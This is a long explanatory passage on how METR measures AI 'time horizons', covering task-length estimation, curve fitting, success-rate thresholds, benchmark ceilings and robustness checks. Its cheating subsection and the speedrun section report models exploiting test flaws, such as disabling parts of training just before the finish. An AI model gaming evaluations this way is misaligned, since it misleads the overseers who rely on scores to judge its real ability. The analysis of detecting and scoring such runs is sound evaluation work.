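Such errors can be uneven across tasks. In the SWE-bench Verified comparison in the previous section, the annotators' estimates were far too short for METR's contractors on easy issues but roughly right on two longer ones. The annotators had in mind an engineer who knew the code. An estimator must therefore state whose time the estimate describes, as an evaluator must when timing people.

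METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. To measure it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, METR had to estimate the effort behind work that people had already done. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, METR interviewed two of the project's most active contributors and also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. METR converted this to roughly $2,500 by assuming a rate of $150 an hour, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

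The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but neither involved timing anyone, so they could both be wrong in the same direction. The interviews also showed that most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work. An estimator who sees only the finished improvement may count only the hours needed to write that code and leave out the failed ideas that came before it. This problem applies to any research task. Dropping failed attempts from a human baseline has a similar effect, because the hours spent on them aren't counted in the task's length.

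Wide bands, such as the two to four and four to eight hours that OpenAI uses for research tasks, make estimation easier because the estimator only has to choose the right band, not the number of minutes. Some tasks will still end up in the wrong band, and if the mistakes are random, they make the bands look more alike than they are. OpenAI's success rates for the two bands may therefore understate how much harder the longer tasks are for its agents.

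### Estimates by language models

A language model can estimate the lengths of thousands of tasks for very little money. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses such estimates to calculate time horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The estimates are of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI assistance.

This lets the evaluator choose a reference population just by describing it in the prompt. But the model's answers may not match that group's real times. The poor estimates that Romero and colleagues got from language models on TIMSS, the international school test, are a reason for caution.

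The post compares its method with METR's and notes that METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench. It says that people finish sooner with AI help, which would lower METR's horizons for a model of the same ability. AI help probably does lower the horizons, but by a different mechanism. METR fixes the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so AI help would raise the scores that people reach in that time, and with them the score that the AI needs to pass.

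The post's author also finds it remarkable how well a single curve fits the WeirdML horizons of models from June 2023 to February 2026. The good fit is evidence of a steady trend, but it is little evidence that the estimated task lengths are correct. If the language model's estimates were all three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, and the curve would fit just as well.

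A subtler error would also go unnoticed. Suppose the language model estimates a task of *t* hours at *t*^0.8 hours. It would estimate one-hour tasks correctly but increasingly underestimate longer ones, putting a 16-hour task at about nine hours. The logarithm of every task length, and therefore of every horizon, would shrink by a fifth. An exponential trend would still look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but its slope would be gentler, so a true doubling time of four months would appear as five.

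Evaluators can detect both kinds of error only by comparing the estimates with measured times. They could give a researcher or a language model tasks that people have already completed, hide the times, and check how far off the estimates are at each task length. For a language model, the times should also never have been public, because the model might have learned them in training.

Even this check is less reliable for long tasks, because measured times exist only for tasks that at least one person finished. Those tasks are probably easier than tasks that look about as long but that nobody finished. Someone who accurately estimates times for the finished tasks could therefore still underestimate the unfinished ones. To find out, evaluators would need to pay people to keep working on some of the tasks that others abandoned.

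## Turning success rates into a time horizon

Once each task has a length, METR has the AI attempt all of them and fits a curve to the results. METR now makes six attempts at each task, compared with eight in the original study, and scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. The curve gives the probability *P* that the AI completes a task of length *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

This is the logistic curve described earlier, written without logarithms. The two unknowns are *h*, the AI's 50% horizon, and *b*, the slope. METR chooses the values that make the AI's actual passes and failures most probable. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1, so *P* is 50% whatever the slope.

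The slope determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success if the slope is 1, and cuts them by about a third if the slope is 0.6. An AI with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed in about 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

The method resembles item response theory, which infers each task's difficulty from the test-takers' own passes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* instead bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans, so METR can state its result in hours.

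Some of METR's tasks come in families of close variants, and a large family could dominate the fit. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task with no variants has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as one task and counting it as 16. METR also applies regularization, a penalty on extreme values, and corrected a mistake in this step in March 2026.

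METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeating this fit on 10,000 bootstrap samples of the data. The bootstrap draws task families first because an AI that fails one variant of a task will often fail the others, so 16 variants contain less information than 16 unrelated tasks.

All the AI models are tested on the same tasks, so the errors in their estimated horizons tend to go in the same direction. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for their length, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the estimated rate of progress from one model to the next hardly changes. The original study estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which is proportionally much narrower than the interval for any recent model's horizon.

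### From 50% to 80% and 99%

To find the horizon at another success rate *p*, set *P* equal to *p* in the formula and solve for the task length:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25. With a slope of 0.6, raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.1, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 1.2 hours at 80%. These values roughly match METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

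| Success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

For the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.77. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

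That expectation depends on the slope staying about the same. For example, one model might have a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.86, and another a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. The second model's horizon is six times as long at 50%, but only three times as long at 80% (71 minutes against 24), and at 99% it is shorter (20 seconds against 34). So a longer 50% horizon does not guarantee a longer 99% horizon, which matters to anyone who needs an AI to be highly reliable. The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons suggests that its curve is flatter than those of earlier models, although with so few long tasks this could be noise.

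The 99% figures in the table are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish such horizons. To measure a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, it would need many tasks of about that length, and the original suite had only 66 tasks under a minute. If an AI always failed one of those 66, or if one task's scoring program rejected correct answers, the AI's average could not exceed 98.5%. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

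METR's employees passed only 95% of their attempts at the 66 tasks, so a 99% standard would require more of the AI than they achieved. The logistic curve also fits less well near 99%. In the original study, success rates jumped at a task length of about one minute, where the suite changes from single-step questions to longer tasks. A logistic curve can't reproduce such a jump, so the task length it gives for 99% success depends on how the fit smooths the jump.

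### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

A long task in METR's sense is one where later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system. METR counts a set of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of the AI could do the problems in parallel. An AI could therefore spend days on simple, repetitive work and still have a short horizon. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI runs for 12 hours, or that someone can leave it alone for that long.

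Models also usually fail for reasons other than running out of time. When METR's researchers read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model, they attributed 16 to the model abandoning the task prematurely. Two involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 12 of 31 failed runs by the older GPT-4. The two sets of runs are not fully comparable because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

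According to METR, a horizon of eight hours, the length of a working day, does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The hours are how long the tasks would take someone new to the project, the tasks cover only a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The original study rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

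Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that people are likely to read too much even into the 80% horizons. He points out that none of the tasks involve working or competing with others and that very few punish mistakes. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. If he means that the trend is also uninformative about software work, he goes too far, because progress was no slower on the messier tasks. But a program scored those tasks too, so they can't show how models do on work that no program can score.

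Data from AI companies' own work give some idea of the difference. The October success rates given earlier for OpenAI's research tasks were 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% for those that take four to eight. If the tasks in each band cluster around its middle on a logarithmic scale, these rates imply a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Success also depends on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

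*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting the company's results upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The calculation above does not include this adjustment, so the exact match is partly luck. The article puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes. It finds that these figures differ from what METR's trend would imply for current models by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

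The article concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap may come from whose hours the companies count. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a difference that large would reduce the gap from 33 times to between two and seven. The article's comparison also uses an extrapolation from Epoch's Capabilities Index, not horizons that METR measured. So the evidence is fairly strong that real research is harder for AI than METR's tasks, but the factor of 33 is not a good measure of how much harder.

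### How cheating changes the horizon

A time horizon also depends on what counts as a pass. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag runs in which an AI may have exploited a flaw in the test. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Correcting for cheating is routine for most models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and its result depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

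The flatness of the curve helps explain the huge range. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the AI passes half of its attempts at 11.3-hour tasks under the strictest rule. Its horizon would rise to 71 hours if its success rate on those tasks rose to 75%, and to 270 hours if it rose to 87%. A moderate disagreement about how to score some runs therefore produces horizons that range from a day and a half of work to more than six weeks.

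Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of ability, because an AI that copies the expected answer has not shown that it can do the work. Discarding the runs where the AI cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them honestly as it did on the rest. But an AI probably cheats more when it can't find a proper solution, in which case discarding those runs makes the horizon too long. Counting them as failures can make it too short, since the AI might have solved some of the tasks if cheating had been impossible. This rule is still the best of the three for most purposes, because an employer couldn't use a result the AI got by cheating.

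How success is scored also matters in runs without cheating. METR's follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. A stricter definition of a finished task would give the same AI a shorter horizon, even with the same tasks and human times.

### Why the suite had a ceiling at 16 hours

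In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find where an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

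Under this formula, strong models differ little in their success rates on long tasks. With a slope of 0.6, an AI with a 16-hour horizon passes 50% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and an AI with a 32-hour horizon passes 60%. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if an AI always passed or always failed each task, so that repeated attempts added no noise, the choice of 31 tasks would give its average success rate a standard error of about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between the two AIs. Testing both on the same tasks makes it easier to tell which is better, but not to estimate either horizon in hours.

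The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a low horizon but few long ones to rule out a high one. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and the human times for many of the longest tasks were guesses (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

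In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half her median, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. Lee is more cautious. He accepts that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but says the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

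Even the bottom of the new model's interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the earlier time-horizon estimate of about five hours for Opus 4.5, though that estimate also had a wide interval. The results are good evidence that the new model is capable, but weak evidence about how fast progress was between the two releases.

### Results on the harder tasks of November 2026

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy. Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's longer TH2 tasks on 20 November 2026. Their paper's title describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

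One of the new tasks asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Companies train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check. This is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks.

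Tasks that test judgement don't fit easily into the horizon formula. Someone has to decide what counts as a pass, and if a model fails every attempt, we can infer only that its horizon is probably shorter than the tasks. Likewise, if it keeps passing the longest tasks, we can infer only that its horizon is probably longer than they are. METR can therefore extend its chart to longer horizons for coding while having no comparable number for judgement.

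Others have estimated current horizons indirectly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* explains that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch's index. The article also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Estimates like his rely on the old relationship between index and horizon continuing above the ceiling, which only tests on longer tasks can confirm.

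### The length at which an AI matches human reliability

The 50% and 80% targets are arbitrary, and people often fall short of them on long tasks. The proposal in the previous section to compare AI with human success rates avoids a fixed target. It fits the same kind of curve to the passes and failures of METR's contractors, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. The AI is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

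GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, but its curve crossed the human curve at about 4.5 hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than that, but their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Measured by the crossing point, horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

Calling the human curve's 50% point *h*ₕ and its slope *b*ₕ, the two curves cross at the length *t* where

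ln *t* = (*b* ln *h* − *b*ₕ ln *h*ₕ) / (*b* − *b*ₕ)

The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so when the slopes are close, a small change in either one can greatly change the time at which the curves cross. For example, if people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, and an AI's 50% horizon is fixed at three hours, the curves cross at 9.5 hours when the AI's slope is 0.8, at 96 hours when it is 0.6, and at about 3,000 hours when it is 0.55.

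This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope was almost the same as the human slope, and the calculation gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The proposal warns against taking the figure seriously and interprets it as a sign that the model had basically caught up with METR's existing human baselines.

That conclusion depends heavily on how well the human contractors performed. The fitted human curve gives a success rate of about 22% on METR's longest tasks, and METR thinks its contractors had too little incentive to finish such tasks. If better-motivated people were about twice as successful on them, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall from 845,000 years to 35.9 minutes. The forecast date at which AI overtakes people at every task length would move only from early to late 2026, but that forecast relies on a curve that rises faster than an exponential.

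The fitted human curve also implies that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. The proposal therefore questions why an AI should need a 50% success rate at that length to count as human-level. But nobody has timed people on month-long tasks for METR's suite, so the 3% is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The comparison does show a weakness in using a fixed success rate as the target. Until METR has better human results on long tasks, however, the comparison is better for checking whether an AI is ahead of a particular group of people than for estimating a length in hours.

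### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon also comes from a point where two curves cross, but it measures effort in dollars instead of hours. The curves show how much improvement people and an AI each achieve for a given budget. The AI is better value at budgets below the crossing point, and people are better value above it. METR had found in earlier tests that AI agents often do small, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow, a pattern that makes the curves cross.

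METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. By the time of the study, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 documented improvements. METR started its AI agents from record number 78, set in March 2026, and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this budget covers both running the AI and the computing for its experiments.

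The human curve uses the previous section's estimate of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The AI models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate, people would achieve a gain of about 1.3% for $3,300, so the best AI matched that gain at the same cost but achieved less than people would at higher spending.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project. He singled out one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 for praise and described most of the other ideas as adjusting parameters. Models also tried to cheat here, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so METR had to decide which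 gains were genuine.

Unlike a pass mark, this design gives credit for partial improvement and doesn't require anyone to choose a success rate. But the unit still depends on the estimate of what each 1% costs people. An AI that gained 1.5% early on and then stopped improving would have an expenditure horizon of $3,750 if each 1% cost people $2,500, and $7,500 if each 1% cost them $5,000.

METR's figures suggest that the human cost of a 1% gain may not be constant. The Decoder gives the total speedup as 33 times, which is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, these gains would have cost about $880,000, but METR estimates the total human effort at $250,000. The figures would be consistent if early improvements were much cheaper than recent ones. In that case, the horizon would depend on the record from which the AI starts.

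METR compares the AI horizons with the $250,000 of human effort and concludes that AI working alone has barely contributed to progress on the speedrun. The comparison is fair for the models METR tested, but it did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and a newer model could make more progress before it plateaus. The study also did not test researchers using AI as a tool, which is how they usually work. In principle, people who choose well when to use AI should do better than either people or AI alone. METR cautions that people did worse with AI than without it in some of its earlier work, and says that a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would be extremely informative.

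## Testing the time horizon for error

METR's confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite and for variation between a model's attempts. They don't account for three other possible errors: the logistic curve may have the wrong shape, the human times may be wrong, and the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. METR and outside researchers have tested all three, mostly on the suite of about 230 tasks that METR used before November 2026.

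Many of the tests focus on Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes is near the upper end of the task lengths in that suite, where few tasks constrain the curve, so changes in method tend to affect its horizon more than those of other models.

### The shape of the curve

METR's program was meant to find the curve that made a model's results most probable, but until 3 March 2026 it mistakenly also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, and affected earlier models' horizons less.

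Flattening the curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results mainly determine the curve at high success rates, and a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its results determine the lower part of the curve, and a flatter curve there reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was.

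A model's failures on very easy tasks can have a similar effect. METR took Opus 4.6's results, changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass, and refitted the curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

This happens because a steep curve treats failure on an easy task as almost impossible. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the chance of failing a one-minute task is 1 in 721. With a slope of 0.6, it is 1 in 53. A few such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. In principle, failing a trivial task can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon, which is a flaw in a measure of ability. Among the models METR checked, the change substantially reduced only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

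The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. In its January note, METR points out that doing better on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower a model's 80% horizon. It recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks. METR kept the logistic curve partly because it is easy to understand and partly for speed, since reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

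In March, METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had some chance of failure. Another gave all models the same slope. Others replaced the logistic curve with different curves or averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. Reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Most of them shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon.

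To compare the fits, METR used a leave-one-family-out test. For each family of similar tasks, it removed that family from a model's results, fitted the curve to the rest, and used the curve to predict how the model would do on the missing family. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the model's results on the remaining variants would have made the missing result much easier to predict.

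The logistic curve with a common slope made the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed the result with their own tests in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where a common slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

METR's figures imply that the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of just over eight hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour and a half. This makes it more likely that the model's own curve is unusually flat partly because of noise. But if two models share a slope, the one with the longer 50% horizon must also have the longer horizon at every other success rate, so a common slope would hide a real difference in reliability.

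*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces the logistic with a step-shaped curve that assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. For 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, the step-shaped curve's Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and results) was 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic. The doubling time of the 50% horizon was 130 days, compared with 121 for the logistic. METR also tried this kind of curve but did not list it among those that did best in its own test.

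*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, and also fitted a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave similar model rankings, and horizons of the same order of magnitude. So the choice of curve affects whether a horizon is eight hours or twelve, but has much less effect on the ranking or the rate of progress.

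### The choice of tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI companies can't train on them, but 34 of the 228 are public: 28 from HCAST, one of the 66 shortest tasks, and all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite. If a model had learned the public tasks in training, its horizon should fall when METR leaves them out. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5–10% or less, and it sometimes rose. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

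The evidence mostly suggests that Opus 4.6 did not memorize the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Four of those problems account for almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. On one, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On the other three, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. These problems involve making something run faster or score higher, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of that kind.

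The private-only figure is therefore not necessarily more accurate. If the model's high scores reflect real skill, leaving out the tasks where it earned them makes the horizon too short. Either way, a handful of long tasks can move a horizon by almost five hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and says this uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction.

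METR found that the new tasks in the January 2026 revision of the suite changed individual models' estimated horizons by between −57% and +55%. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so changing the tasks can affect the measured rate of progress as well as the horizons.

Resampling the tasks can't reveal a bias that affects the whole suite. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, and according to the January note, this could favour or disfavour AI. The tasks must also be ones that a program can score, and companies train their models heavily on work of that kind.

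### Noise in the human times

METR's task lengths are noisy, whether measured or estimated. METR compared the times of people who completed the same task to get the factor of three given earlier, within which about 80% of attempts fall. To check the estimates, it used tasks that researchers had estimated before people completed them, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the times people took.

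The tasks with the longest estimates include more overestimates than underestimates, because a task can be in that group either because it is long or because its estimate is too high. This noise therefore doesn't average out among them. For example, suppose tasks typically take one hour and 80% of them take between six minutes and ten hours. If estimates are as noisy as METR found, a task estimated at 24 hours would typically take only about 11.

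When a strong model passes tasks whose recorded lengths are too long, its 50% horizon is also too long. Noise in the recorded lengths tends to shorten the 80% horizon instead. If a ten-hour task is recorded as taking one hour, the model's failure on it lowers its measured reliability on one-hour tasks.

METR first tried treating every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so they don't depend on a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated. But they are extrapolations of the curve, because the adjusted data contain no task longer than eight hours.

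The second remedy was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Since METR can't remove the noise, it added more and watched what happened:

1. METR estimated the noise already in the task lengths. It used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of one person's time, divided by √*n* for the mean of *n* people's times, and 1.05 for an estimate. It treated the lengths of the shortest tasks as exact.
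2. It multiplied the task lengths by extra random noise and recalculated the horizon, using 200 simulated datasets for each level of noise. The level is λ, where λ = 1 adds as much variance as METR thinks the data already contain.
3. It fitted the formula "new horizon = observed horizon × e^(βλ)" to the results, which gives a value for β.
4. It extended the formula back to λ = −1, which represents data with no noise. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−β).

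For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours and 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. That implies a β of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would make the horizon about 57% longer on average. METR combined the correction with several curves and with the private tasks:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
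| Logistic, common slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Logistic, success rate at most 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

The percentages show the effect of the noise correction alone. Before the correction, the common slope gave a much shorter horizon than the usual method, but afterwards the two horizons were very similar. This suggests that noise in the task lengths accounts for part of the disagreement between the curves.

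SIMEX is weakest in its last step, which assumes that a formula fitted to simulations with more noise than the real data also holds for less noise. Even within the simulations, the results vary widely. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of the horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. One of METR's flexible curves sometimes never fell to 50% on the noisy data, so it gave no horizon. Overall, METR judges that noise may inflate the best models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but it can't rule out any cut between 0% and 60%.

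SIMEX also corrects only for random errors that differ from task to task. If researchers systematically overestimated or underestimated long tasks, adding random noise to their estimates would not reveal the bias. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizon, because those models' horizons were further from the end of the suite.

### Failed attempts and differences between people

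METR's March analysis did not account for people who failed to complete a task. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reported in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28–47%.

That is about as large as the SIMEX correction, but in the opposite direction. If both corrections applied fully to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below METR's estimate of 12. Nobody has estimated the two together, and they may not combine so simply. METR found that most reasonable changes to its method shorten recent 50% horizons, but that finding depends partly on which changes it tried.

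ErnestScribbler also treated METR's task lengths as uncertain rather than fixed, to account for the small number of people per task and the tasks that nobody completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors in the lengths of different tasks largely cancel when the curve combines so many tasks.

An error shared by all the task times doesn't cancel out. If everyone METR timed were slower than a typical professional by the usual difference between one person and another, every task time would be too long, and so would every time horizon. ErnestScribbler estimates this effect at a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is close to the factor of 2.2 that corresponds to METR's own measured logarithmic standard deviation of 0.78.

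The reanalysis comes from one person, who says they developed the analysis ideas jointly with AI and that AI wrote practically all the code. The code is public, so others can check it. The estimate for failed attempts deserves the most scrutiny, because it depends on why people failed.

### Which errors cancel in the doubling time

In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, even when the horizons changed by more than a factor of two. Logarithms explain why. If every recorded task length is *c* times the true one, every horizon is also *c* times too long:

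log₂(*c* × *h*) = log₂ *c* + log₂ *h*

On a logarithmic chart, the error moves every point up by the same distance, log₂ *c*, so the slope of the trend and the doubling time stay the same.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope, as in the earlier example of a language model that underestimates longer tasks by more. If a task of *t* hours has a recorded length of *t*^*k* hours, the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by *k*. The table shows four models released four months apart, with the true horizon doubling from each model to the next.

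| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 4 months |
| All task lengths doubled | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 4 months |
| Error growing with length (*k* = 1.2) | 1 h | 2.3 h | 5.3 h | 12.1 h | 3.3 months |

ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error that can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. The harder tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and progress would look slower than it was.

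The size of the effect depends on where the error occurs. Suppose the people who did METR's longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, and the difference grew steadily over the suite's 10,000-fold range of task lengths. If the measured doubling time were four months, the true one would be about 3.7 months. But if the same twofold difference arose entirely between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, the true doubling time in that range would be 3.2 months. The doubling time is therefore more reliable when measured over many years than over the last one or two. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

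A steady doubling time in the past is also weaker evidence about the future than it looks. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results. All four predicted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas METR's alternative curves mostly make them even longer. The 80% horizon therefore seems less certain than the small changes in METR's SIMEX results suggest.

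### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Even perfectly measured human times would be of little use if they were unrelated to how difficult tasks are for AI. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

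They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Difficulty could rise or stay level as human time increased, but not fall. The more elaborate of their two versions used item response theory to infer each task's difficulty from which AI models passed it, while allowing related tasks to resemble each other. They also allowed for repeated attempts tending to have the same result. In 83% of cases, a model passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

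The spline was close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time a task takes people barely predicts how hard it is for AI. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

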